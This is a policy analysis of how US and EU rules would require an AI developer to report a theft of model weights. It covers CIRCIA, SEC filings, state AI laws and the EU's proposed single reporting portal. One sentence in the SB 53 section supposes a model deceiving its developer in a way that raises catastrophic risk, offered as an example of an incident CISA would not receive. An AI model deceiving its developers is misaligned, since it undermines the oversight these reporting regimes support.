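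GAO published the results of the third panel on 28 September 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a security consultancy's blog post, describes the panel as a three-hour meeting in July of six industry representatives, two each from energy, finance and health care. GAO chose them from organisations that had filed comments on the CIRCIA proposal or on an earlier White House request for views. A few of them gave the example of a credit union that would have to report a single incident to its regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, and to the SEC within four business days. Each agency also defined a reportable incident differently.

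These conflicts are real, but a panel of six people from organisations that had already taken part in the debate can't show how common they are. In GAO's summary, "most participants" can mean four people. None of the six represented an AI developer, so the panel is evidence about banks, hospitals and power companies. Its findings apply to AI developers only where they have the same duties, mainly under Item 1.05 and CIRCIA.

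### When CISA would accept another agency's report

CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it must report much the same information to another federal agency at about the same time. In its 2024 proposal, CISA read the statute as setting five conditions:

1. A law, regulation or contract must require the report to the other agency. A voluntary report does not count, so a developer that called the FBI on the first day would still have to report to CISA.
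2. The report must contain substantially similar information. The other agency's form can look different, but its answers must allow CISA to carry out the same analysis.
3. CISA must receive the report by the time the company would have had to send it to CISA directly.
4. CISA and the other agency must have signed a formal agreement under CIRCIA to share such reports. An ordinary information-sharing arrangement is not enough.
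5. The two agencies must have a working mechanism for passing the report on in time.

The timing condition is strict. If the other agency requires a report within 36 hours, the agency has another 36 hours to forward it to CISA, but if it allows 72 hours, it would have to forward the report instantly. CIRCIA separately requires every federal agency that receives an incident report to give it to CISA within 24 hours. An agency that took the full 24 hours would meet the timing condition only if its own reporting deadline was 48 hours or less.

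CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. CISA points out that a 24-hour deadline that starts only when the company confirms the incident could end much later, because confirmation can come days or weeks after that belief.

CISA would list its agreements on a public website. A company that reports to an agency not on the list must also report to CISA. If the agency is listed, the company still has to check that the agreement covers its type of report. CISA could end an agreement, or reconsider it if the other agency changed its rules.

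The exception covers updates to a report only if the agreement specifically includes them. The statute requires updates "promptly", which CISA interprets as within 24 hours. In the invented case, investigators discover on Wednesday 10 March that the intruder reached a second server. The developer might have to tell CISA by Thursday, even if it had validly made its first report to another agency.

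CISA's proposal did not name any existing duty that would qualify. GAO says CISA intends to explore the exception with the financial sector. In February 2026, nearly two years after publishing the proposal, CISA was still asking companies how it could treat another agency's requirement as "substantially similar", according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

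Power companies can use the Department of Energy's incident form for the separate reports that the electricity industry's reliability standards require, according to Ampyx Cyber. But both kinds of report are about the electricity grid, and sharing a form is harder for agencies that want different information.

Even if the exception worked perfectly, it would excuse a company only from reporting to CISA. It does not require any other agency to accept a report made to CISA, so a developer with duties to three other agencies would still have to report to all three.

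### Testing the reports a developer might already have made

The table applies CISA's main conditions to other reports that a theft of weights could require. None of those reports could replace a CIRCIA report without a signed agreement.

| Report | Sent to a federal agency? | Similar content? | In time for CISA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 filing | Yes | No: it can leave out technical details | No: four business days after the company decides the theft is material |
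| Defence contract clause | Yes | Probably | Only if the Defense Department forwards it at once |
| Proposed rule for civilian contractors | Yes | Depends on the final rule | Only if the agency forwards it at once |
| California SB 53 | No | No: only a short description | No: 15 days |
| New York and Illinois AI laws | No | No: only a short description | Possibly: 72 hours |
| EU reports | No | Varies | Varies |

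An SEC filing meets the first condition, since securities law requires it and the SEC is a federal agency. It does not meet the condition on content, because it can leave out the technical details that CISA wants. A developer could not safely add those details, because the filing is public and the thief could read it.

The SEC deadline is also too late. In the invented case, the developer would have to report to CISA by Thursday 4 March, but its SEC filing is not due until Tuesday 9 March. Filing early would not help, because the test in CISA's proposal depends on when the other law *requires* the report, not when the company sends it.

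A state AI report does not qualify for CIRCIA's exception, which covers only reports to federal agencies. This is true even in New York and Illinois, where the 72-hour deadline based on reasonable belief closely matches CIRCIA's. CISA could not extend the exception by signing an agreement with California, because Congress would have to amend the statute. In most cases there would be no state report to share anyway, because of the injury condition.

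The defence contract clause is the best candidate for a report that could also count under CIRCIA. It already requires a report to a federal agency within 72 hours, and the department also asks how the attacker got in. Suppose the stolen weights had been on a server that handled restricted military documents. The developer could report to the Defense Department at 08:55 on Thursday and be on time, but for that report to count under CIRCIA, CISA would have to receive it by 09:00. A shared portal could deliver it within those five minutes, but an official forwarding emails probably could not. The clause would not cover a theft from the developer's ordinary commercial servers, where most copies of the weights are likely to be.

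### The White House's promise

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director is responsible for coordinating efforts to streamline federal cybersecurity rules. Its director, Sean Cairncross, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final CIRCIA rule fit existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). CIRCIA requires CISA to harmonise its rule with similar existing requirements "to the maximum extent practicable", as an article in Lawfare points out.

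CISA does not appear to have published the final rule, so nobody outside government can check this yet. CISA could fulfill the promise by naming the duties that qualify in the rule or by loosening the test for similar content. It would still need to sign agreements, and the rule can't change the SEC's deadline or its requirement to tell the public.

The government's record gives some reason for doubt. GAO reports that an interagency forum on cybersecurity regulation has been inactive since late 2024. The White House promised to streamline the rules in a strategy published in March 2026, but had not released an implementation plan by July. GAO sent questions to the National Cyber Director's office in September 2025 and had received no answers by June 2026.

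### Federal rules that could replace a state report

SB 53 approaches the problem from the other direction. The California Legislature allowed the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards could take the place of California's. Cal OES can do this only if two conditions are met:

- The federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter.
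- The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines in terms of frontier models.

A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule must first declare this to Cal OES. It then meets California's reporting duty to the extent that it complies with the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California.

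New York's and Illinois's laws also let certain federal rules substitute for their own requirements. But each state has a separate provision, so a developer could not assume that a federal rule accepted by California would satisfy the other two.

Cal OES has probably not designated anything, because there has been no obvious candidate. None of the federal rules that GAO found by June 2026 was written for AI developers, and a general cybersecurity rule would not easily meet the second condition.

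It would be hard to show that CIRCIA, once it takes effect, qualifies as stricter than SB 53's reporting duty as a whole. It would be stricter in some respects, allowing 72 hours instead of 15 days, requiring much more detail and covering thefts that have injured nobody. But it has no equivalent of California's 24-hour alert for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it would not cover every critical safety incident. For example, a model might deceive its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk without causing any of the four results that make an incident reportable to CISA. A small laboratory that trained a frontier model could also fall under SB 53 without being a covered entity under CIRCIA.

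The condition about purpose is harder to meet. DHS has described CIRCIA as helping to preserve national security, economic security, and public health and safety, and a developer could argue that this includes preventing catastrophes. However, CIRCIA is meant to help the government respond to attacks on computer systems of every kind, and Congress passed it before any of the state AI laws existed. A court could reasonably conclude that Congress did not intend CIRCIA to address the specific risks from frontier models that SB 53 defines.

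Designating CIRCIA could also deprive California of the information it most wants. Suppose a developer reports a theft to CISA and learns a year later that the thief has used the model to injure someone. The injury makes the theft reportable in California. If CIRCIA had replaced the state duty, the developer might have to update CISA but not notify Cal OES.

Designation would bring little benefit in any case. Without an injury, the developer usually owes no state report that a federal one could replace. After an injury, designation in all three states could save the developer three reports, but those are among the shortest it would have to write.

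Cal OES can also designate guidance that is not legally binding. A federal agency could therefore write a voluntary reporting standard for frontier AI developers, and California could accept it without waiting for Congress. The agency could design the standard to meet both of SB 53's conditions and to include weight theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Federal AI legislation and a central recipient

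Congress could instead replace the state duties with a federal one. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main AI bill before Congress.

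For stolen weights, the effect of any such bill depends on whether the theft itself is reportable, which agency receives the report, and whether the state duties survive. A bill that overrode the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty would reduce the number of reports because no agency would be left to receive them. If the bill copied California's definition and named one federal recipient, a developer would send one report instead of three after a theft that led to injury, but still none under AI law after a theft that did not. If it made the theft itself reportable and left the state laws in place, the government would learn more, and the developer would have to file one more report.

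Officials and AI companies have discussed what federal reporting might look like, including at a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 May 2026. NIST's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a "designated government body or authority". They don't specify which body this should be, or whether there should be only one. They recommend using the strengths of existing institutions to respond to incidents, which might be a reason to choose an agency like CISA over a new AI office.

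The slides distinguish mandatory reporting from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments continually exchange warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, runs a sharing scheme that covers threats of unauthorised access to models but has no role in mandatory reports. The slides warn against designing such schemes in a way that accidentally triggers a reporting duty. For example, a developer that noticed an attempt to steal its weights might hesitate to warn its competitors if the warning could later be used to prove that it already believed a reportable theft had occurred. A law with a central recipient could prevent this by stating that a warning to other developers does not start the reporting deadline.

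The slides also warn against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The first warning is a fair objection to requiring a detailed report within 72 hours, but less so to requiring a short notice that the developer can add to later. The second is more serious for weight theft, because an agency that learns of a theft within a day can do little unless it has people who can trace the copy, judge what the model could help the thief do and warn likely targets.

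### The case against merging the reports

Healey argues that attempts to harmonise reporting will fail until governments work out why they want each report. The decisions an agency needs to make should determine how quickly it gets a report and what the report contains. On this view, a common form is premature because nobody has established what its readers would do with the answers.

The theft of model weights illustrates his point. CISA needs to learn the attacker's methods quickly to warn other companies, while an AI safety office needs to know how capable the model is and whether the thief has all the files needed to run it. A state that accepted CISA's proposed report in place of its own could receive a detailed account of the compromised server but learn almost nothing about the model.

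The council's modular form partly addresses this objection. Agencies could share the basic facts, such as when the theft occurred and how the thief got in, and put their other questions in separate modules. An AI module could ask which model the thief took, whether the files were encrypted, and what the developer's tests had shown about the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer would still have to answer every agency's questions, but it would describe the break-in only once. This would help even a company with many lawyers, because in the first few days only a handful of engineers may know what happened, and they would also be trying to stop the break-in.

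Merging reports could also leave states without their own information about AI incidents. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report to the legislature each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If developers reported under a federal rule that sent nothing to the state, an empty annual report could mean either that there had been no incidents or that California had not heard about them. The attorney general would also find it harder to enforce state law, because a developer that broke the designated federal rule would be violating state law too, and the state might never find out.

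California can avoid this because SB 53 permits Cal OES to designate a federal rule but doesn't require it to. Cal OES could wait for a rule that gives the state a copy of each report. The federal government might object to sharing full reports, particularly if they described how a developer stores its weights, but it could send a summary instead. The state would lose little, since its own report requires only a few sentences.

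Relying on one agency is also risky. In September 2026, CISA had hundreds of critical vacancies and was about to start filling them (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Earlier that year, a lapse in government funding forced it to cancel public meetings on the CIRCIA rule. If CISA were the only recipient, a similar lapse could leave a report of stolen weights unread for weeks. Separate reports are inefficient, but they make it less likely that every authority will miss the same theft.

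This is a strong argument against having only one authority receive reports, but companies could still use a single form. A company could submit a report once through a shared system that delivers it to every authority at the same moment, without waiting for an official at CISA to forward it. Each authority would keep its own copy and its own power to act. Similarly, the second GAO panel wanted reciprocity agreements that would let a company use one process to meet several agencies' needs, according to the trade site Cybersecurity Dive. A shared system would still attract hackers, and an outage would affect every authority at once, so companies would need another way to report in an emergency.

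## The EU plan for one reporting portal

The European Commission proposed a shared system of this kind for the EU in its Digital Omnibus package of 19 November 2025. Companies would submit incident reports through one website, the single-entry point, which would deliver each report to the authorities entitled to receive it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the website. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, gives the principle as "report once, share many".

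Many national governments do not want an EU-wide portal. In October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that would give each country its own portal instead. The European Parliament has not settled its position yet, so the final law could contain either version or a compromise.

### From the company to the authorities

The Commission's portal would take reports under five laws. NIS2 and the GDPR are the two most likely to apply when someone steals weights from an AI developer. The other three mostly bind developers' customers:

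- the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial companies;
- the eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity and related services such as digital signatures;
- the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive, which covers disruption of essential services, including by physical causes such as floods or sabotage.

If a hacker steals customer records and a private copy of a developer's model from the same bank server, the bank might have to report the attack to its financial regulator under DORA and to a data protection authority under the GDPR. It could send the facts to both at once through the portal.

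According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, a new Article 23a of NIS2 would set up the portal and let a company reuse one notification to meet several legal obligations. A developer that discovered a theft of its weights would go through roughly these steps:

1. The developer decides which laws apply and enters the information that each of them requires. It might identify itself with a European Business Wallet, a digital identity for companies that the Commission proposed alongside the Omnibus.
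2. ENISA carries out an initial check of the submission, as described in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.
3. The portal sends the NIS2 report to the national CSIRT or regulator, and the GDPR notice to the data protection authority.
4. Those authorities handle the case and contact the developer if they need more information.

Kennedys note that the proposal keeps the existing thresholds, deadlines and recipients. A cloud provider would still have 24 hours to send an early warning under NIS2, so the initial check would have to be fast. If a person had to do it, a warning sent on a Saturday night might not reach the CSIRT until Monday. An automatic check for missing fields would avoid that delay.

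In February 2026, the Commission told governments that companies would start using the portal 18 months after the law entered into force, or up to 24 months after if the Commission's own check found that the system was not ready (slides in Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). Until the portal existed, companies would keep sending data breach notices directly to the authorities, under a transitional clause that Conventus Law describes.

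### What the portal would save

In the invented case, the developer submits seven documents by 4 April, not counting letters to users. It could send four of them through the portal, because they go to the national CSIRT or the data protection authority. Two of those four, the full NIS2 notification and the GDPR notice, are due on Thursday 4 March, and the developer could combine them, reducing the total to six. The portal would not change the two reports to the AI Office or the SEC filing.

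The Commission has advertised much larger savings for the whole package, which also changes the rules on cookies, data sharing and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the Commission's figure as €5 billion by 2029. Estimating the portal's share would require knowing how many incidents need more than one report and how much staff time goes on repeating the same facts, since the portal would save only that time and not the time spent working out what happened.

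The Commission published a staff working document with the proposal but no full impact assessment. In *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June 2026 note to governments, the Council of the EU's presidency, then held by Cyprus, wrote that the lack of a full assessment had made the proposal harder to examine. Most of the complaints in the note concern cookies and the definition of personal data, but the lack of evidence is also a problem for the portal. ENISA and national authorities would have to pay to build it straight away, and nobody has measured its benefits well.

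CENTR, an association of the registries that run national internet domains such as .de and .fr, argues that the benefits would go to a limited number of companies, most of them from outside the EU. NIS2, DORA and the GDPR usually assign a company to the authorities of the country where it is established, so a company with customers in 20 countries may still report in only one.

Most frontier developers are American, so they belong to the group CENTR has in mind. A developer with its European headquarters in Ireland would gain little from the portal, because it can usually report a data breach to the Irish authority alone. But if a developer with no EU establishment lost conversations from users across the EU, it could file one submission through the portal instead of at least 27 separate notices.

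CENTR's argument is also less persuasive for a company that has to contact several authorities in the same country. Ireland's CSIRT and data protection authority are separate bodies, and the developer in the invented case has to report to both kinds of authority. But a national portal could solve that problem just as well as an EU one.

### A common form without a common definition

A portal changes where a company sends its report, but not which events it has to report. If a thief takes only the weights, the developer must still work out whether they are trade secrets under NIS2 and whether they contain personal data under the GDPR. Both questions are hard, and the developer would have to answer them before it knew which parts of the form to fill in.

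Still, a common channel could make the reports more consistent. With separate reports, the data protection authority in the invented case could learn about the second server weeks before the CSIRT does. A portal could offer to send each correction to everyone who received the original report. Legislators would not need to change any definition to add this feature.

Reporting forms are already becoming more alike without the portal. In May 2026, EU countries agreed on common templates for NIS2 reports, so a developer can prepare the same information whichever country it reports to. The Omnibus would add a common form for data breaches, which the EDPB would draft and the Commission could then make binding. However, two companies using the same form could still disagree about whether a theft was serious enough to report.

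Industry groups mostly support the portal but want the law to go further. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, asks in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) for one template for all the laws and for matching reporting deadlines, because the current deadlines make companies file updates prematurely. It also wants ENISA to build the portal on the platform that already takes Cyber Resilience Act reports. The main German industry federation, BDI, calls the portal "a helpful first step" in *Digital fitness check*, by Dose, Halada and colleagues, and wants closer alignment of the national laws that implement NIS2. The Czech IT association AAVIT asks for "One incident, one report" in its *Digital omnibus*.

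That slogan is harder to put into practice than a common portal. A 24-hour warning is useful because it is short, while a data protection authority needs to know whose information the thief took. If a single report were due at the earlier deadline, companies would have to describe the victims before identifying them. If it were due later, the CSIRT would lose its early warning. A modular form like the one the US Cyber Incident Reporting Council drafted, with a separate deadline for each module, would avoid both problems.

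### Fewer data breach notices, a day later

The Omnibus does change one trigger. A company must now notify the data protection authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the proposal, it would have to notify only if the breach was likely to put people at *high* risk, and it would have 96 hours instead of 72.

The higher threshold would be the same as the one for telling the people affected. Companies must now report some breaches to the authority but not to the people affected, and the proposal would end that requirement. The authority can currently review such a report, disagree with the company's view that the risk is not high, and order it to warn people. Under the proposal, it would no longer receive the report that might prompt such an order.

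Thefts of weights alone would often fall into this middle group. Suppose the developer's tests show that a stolen model can reproduce some private individuals' names and phone numbers. Today the developer would probably have to notify the authority, because this creates a risk of unwanted calls or fraud. Under the proposal, it could reasonably argue that the risk is not high and that it therefore does not have to notify. If the model had memorised medical records, the developer would probably still have to notify.

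In the invented case, the intruder gained access to readable chatbot conversations. The risk is probably high enough to require a notice even under the higher threshold, but the notice would be due on Friday 5 March instead of Thursday. The extra day might help investigators find out whether the intruder copied the conversations. But the GDPR deadline would then fall a day after the 72-hour NIS2 deadline, instead of at the same time. A developer that wanted to send both reports together through the portal would still have to file by Thursday.

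In their February 2026 joint opinion, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the narrower definition of personal data but supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline. They thought these two changes would reduce companies' work without weakening people's protection. That is plausible for the many minor breaches that authorities now hear about, such as an email sent to the wrong customer, but less convincing for stolen weights, because a developer may not know how much a model has memorised and could underestimate the risk.

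Governments disagreed about the deadline. The presidency kept 72 hours in its earlier drafts, partly because a breach of very sensitive data calls for early notice. It moved to 96 hours in June after several countries asked for a more ambitious text. Its draft also accepted the high-risk threshold.

Conventus Law regrets that the proposal would still require processors to report every personal data breach to the company whose data they handle, whatever the risk. A cloud host storing a developer's chat logs would therefore have to tell the developer even about breaches that the developer would not have to report. This seems right for weight theft, since the host seldom knows enough about the files to judge the risk.

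### Reports to the AI Office

Neither version of the plan appears to include reports under the AI Act. The telecoms company Telefónica pointed out that the Commission's proposal left them out, and DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to add them. The presidency's June 2026 note describes the changes to the cybersecurity provisions article by article and doesn't mention adding them.

There is one hint that the Council may have considered it. The title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position from later that month, lists the AI Act among the laws to be amended, while the title of the Commission's original proposal does not. But the amendment could concern something else, such as the use of sensitive data to train AI systems. Press accounts of the position the Council adopted in October describe its reporting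 plans without mentioning the AI Office.

The AI Office's absence from the portal matters more for weight theft than for most other incidents. The EU code of practice is the only one of the European rules that specifically mentions the exfiltration of model weights, and the AI Office is the authority best placed to judge what a thief could do with them. If the portal included the AI Office, the developer in the invented case could send it a copy of the NIS2 early warning on Tuesday instead of waiting until Saturday.

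The AI Act already relieves some companies of overlapping reports. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law have to report only infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights under Article 73. A similar exception covers AI in medical devices.

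For example, if a provider's credit-scoring system caused serious harm to property, and a financial law already required an equivalent report, the provider would not have to report the harm again under Article 73. It would still have to report any illegal discrimination against applicants by the system, because a report required by a law about computer failures would probably not reveal it.

A frontier developer can't use this exception for a theft of its weights. The exception applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, while Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 is in a different chapter, requires reports to the AI Office and has no exception for equivalent reports. If the developer also sold a high-risk product built on the model, Article 73 might excuse it from some reports about the product, but not from reporting the theft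 of the weights.

Legislators could write a similar exception for Article 55, but it would need to be narrow, because a NIS2 report covers the break-in and its effect on a company's services but need not cover what the stolen model can do. A sensible exception would let the developer reuse its description of the break-in and require it to send the AI Office the other information Article 55 requires. The portal could easily handle this if the law allowed it.

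### Why six governments objected

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden jointly opposed the EU portal. They wrote in an informal discussion paper, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), that it "would only add more complexity". Germany explains in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) that it coordinated its detailed comments on the proposal with France, Italy and the Netherlands. The four countries wanted an EU information point and a more harmonised reporting framework.

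The six countries had enough votes to stop the plan. Four or more countries with over 35% of the EU's population can block a law of this kind in the Council, and these six have nearly two-thirds of the population. By June, more than a dozen countries had backed an information point instead of the portal, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*.

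The concern that an EU portal would add complexity is reasonable. Some countries already have reporting websites connected to their own CSIRTs and regulators. The portal would have to connect to each of these systems, so a report that now goes straight to a national authority would pass through an extra system. For a European company that deals with a single country, this would lengthen the route without reducing the number of recipients.

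CENTR is also concerned that making an EU website the first contact could weaken the relationship between authorities and the technical companies they supervise. Besides collecting reports, a CSIRT helps victims deal with attacks, and companies are more likely to tell it about an uncertain or embarrassing problem if they know the people there.

In February 2026, shortly before the six governments' paper, the Commission and ENISA said that companies would keep their direct ties with national regulators and that member states would have a formal role in designing and overseeing the portal (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform*). They had also held two technical workshops, the second with more than 150 participants from member states. With the portal in place, a developer could still phone the CSIRT on the morning it found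 the theft, and probably should, but might feel less need to call if it had already submitted a form.

### All the reports in one place

Agence Europe reports that several governments also worried about the security of information systems and national security. An EU portal would receive reports from banks, power companies, hospitals and AI developers, including some about weaknesses the victims had not yet fixed. A hacker who broke into it could learn which organisations were vulnerable and how far their investigations had progressed.

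A foreign intelligence agency that can steal a frontier model's weights might also be able to break into the portal. It could then learn from the developer's 72-hour notification which traces investigators had found, and move its copy of the weights to another server.

Government reporting systems are sometimes hacked. In January 2024, hackers broke into an online tool that US chemical plants used to send security information to CISA. The agency found no evidence of data theft but warned companies that the hackers might have accessed site security plans.

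The Commission has promised "robust security safeguards", as quoted in Mondaq's *The European Commission's digital package*. How much an attacker could read would depend on whether the portal stored the reports. If companies encrypted each report on their own computers so that only the final recipient could open it, an attacker who controlled the portal would see little more than who had reported and when. ENISA could then check only the unencrypted part. A portal that kept a searchable archive would be more useful for spotting patterns across Europe, but a breach would do much more damage.

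National portals would limit how many reports a single break-in could expose, but attackers would have 27 systems to try, and some would be less well protected than others. An Irish portal could still hold reports from several leading AI developers, because many large American technology companies have their main European offices in Ireland.

Either version would also need a backup channel for outages, such as a phone line to the CSIRT, and a rule that a company meets its deadline if it reports through the backup in time.

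### The Council's national portals

The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council prefers national portals because they can account for differences between national laws. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the text also provides for an EU-level information point and for more harmonised and cross-border notification. The presidency's June note gives more detail on how such a system would work, though the Council may have changed some of it before October.

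| | Commission's proposal | Council's version |
|---|---|---|
| Where a company reports | One EU portal | A national entry point in each country |
| ENISA's role | Runs the portal | In the June draft, sets up an information point and develops open-source software that countries may use |
| Connection between countries | One system for all of them | In the June draft, countries must "endeavour" to make their entry points work together |
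| Triggers and deadlines under NIS2 | Unchanged | Provisions towards a more harmonised framework |
| Data breach notices | High risk only, within 96 hours | The same in the June draft |
| Reports to the AI Office | Not included | No sign of inclusion |

The June draft left countries a lot of freedom. A national entry point would have to perform at least one of a list of core tasks, and could take on others. ENISA could make non-binding recommendations. When an incident affected several countries, each would control what information it shared and who could see it. A company might therefore find that one country's portal accepted both NIS2 and GDPR reports while another's accepted fewer types.

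A good national portal would be almost as useful to the developer in the invented case as the Commission's. The developer could file its NIS2 and GDPR reports on the same website if both laws assigned it to the same country. The countries might differ, because the assignment under the GDPR depends mainly on where a company has its central administration in the EU or decides how to use personal data, while under NIS2 it depends on where the company manages cybersecurity. A company with its European headquarters in Dublin and its security team in Munich might need two portals.

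A developer without an EU establishment would lose the most from the Council's change. If it had to notify data protection authorities in 27 countries, it might have to use 27 portals, unless the countries linked their portals well enough to pass notices between them. The information point would show the developer where to report but would not forward its notices.

National portals would also be an awkward way to report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and receives reports from the whole EU. Every country would have to connect its portal to that office for the few companies that train frontier models. It would be simpler for the AI Office to keep its own channel and accept a copy of whatever the developer sent to the national authorities.

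Unlike the Commission's portal, the Council's plan could still lead countries to agree on what makes an incident significant, as well as on how to send the report. Fewer companies would then need to study several national laws after a theft. But the June draft replaced the phrase "unified approach" with the weaker "further harmonisation".

### Where the negotiations stand

The Council took longer than planned to reach its position. Ambassadors were due to discuss a draft on 26 June 2026, but AAVIT reports that a group of countries led by Germany got the decision postponed. Ireland took over the presidency in July and obtained the Council's agreement in October. The Dutch government's *Raadscompromis Omnibus Digitaal oktober 2026* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament, confirms that the Council can use this agreement as a mandate for talks with the European Parliament.

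Those talks can't begin until Parliament has a position too. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. On 25 June they published a joint draft report that includes cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council announced its own, and it does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

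The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, supports the Commission's version. It wants a single entry point where one comprehensive report can satisfy all the relevant rules. Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains* reports that the committee also wants ENISA to receive enough money and specialist staff for its new tasks.

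If Parliament sides with the Commission, the compromise might be national portals that must accept each other's reports, or an EU portal only for companies that have to notify several countries. Either would help a frontier developer with no European office. Any change is years away. If the law entered into force on 1 July 2027, companies would start using the Commission's portal in January 2029 at the earliest.
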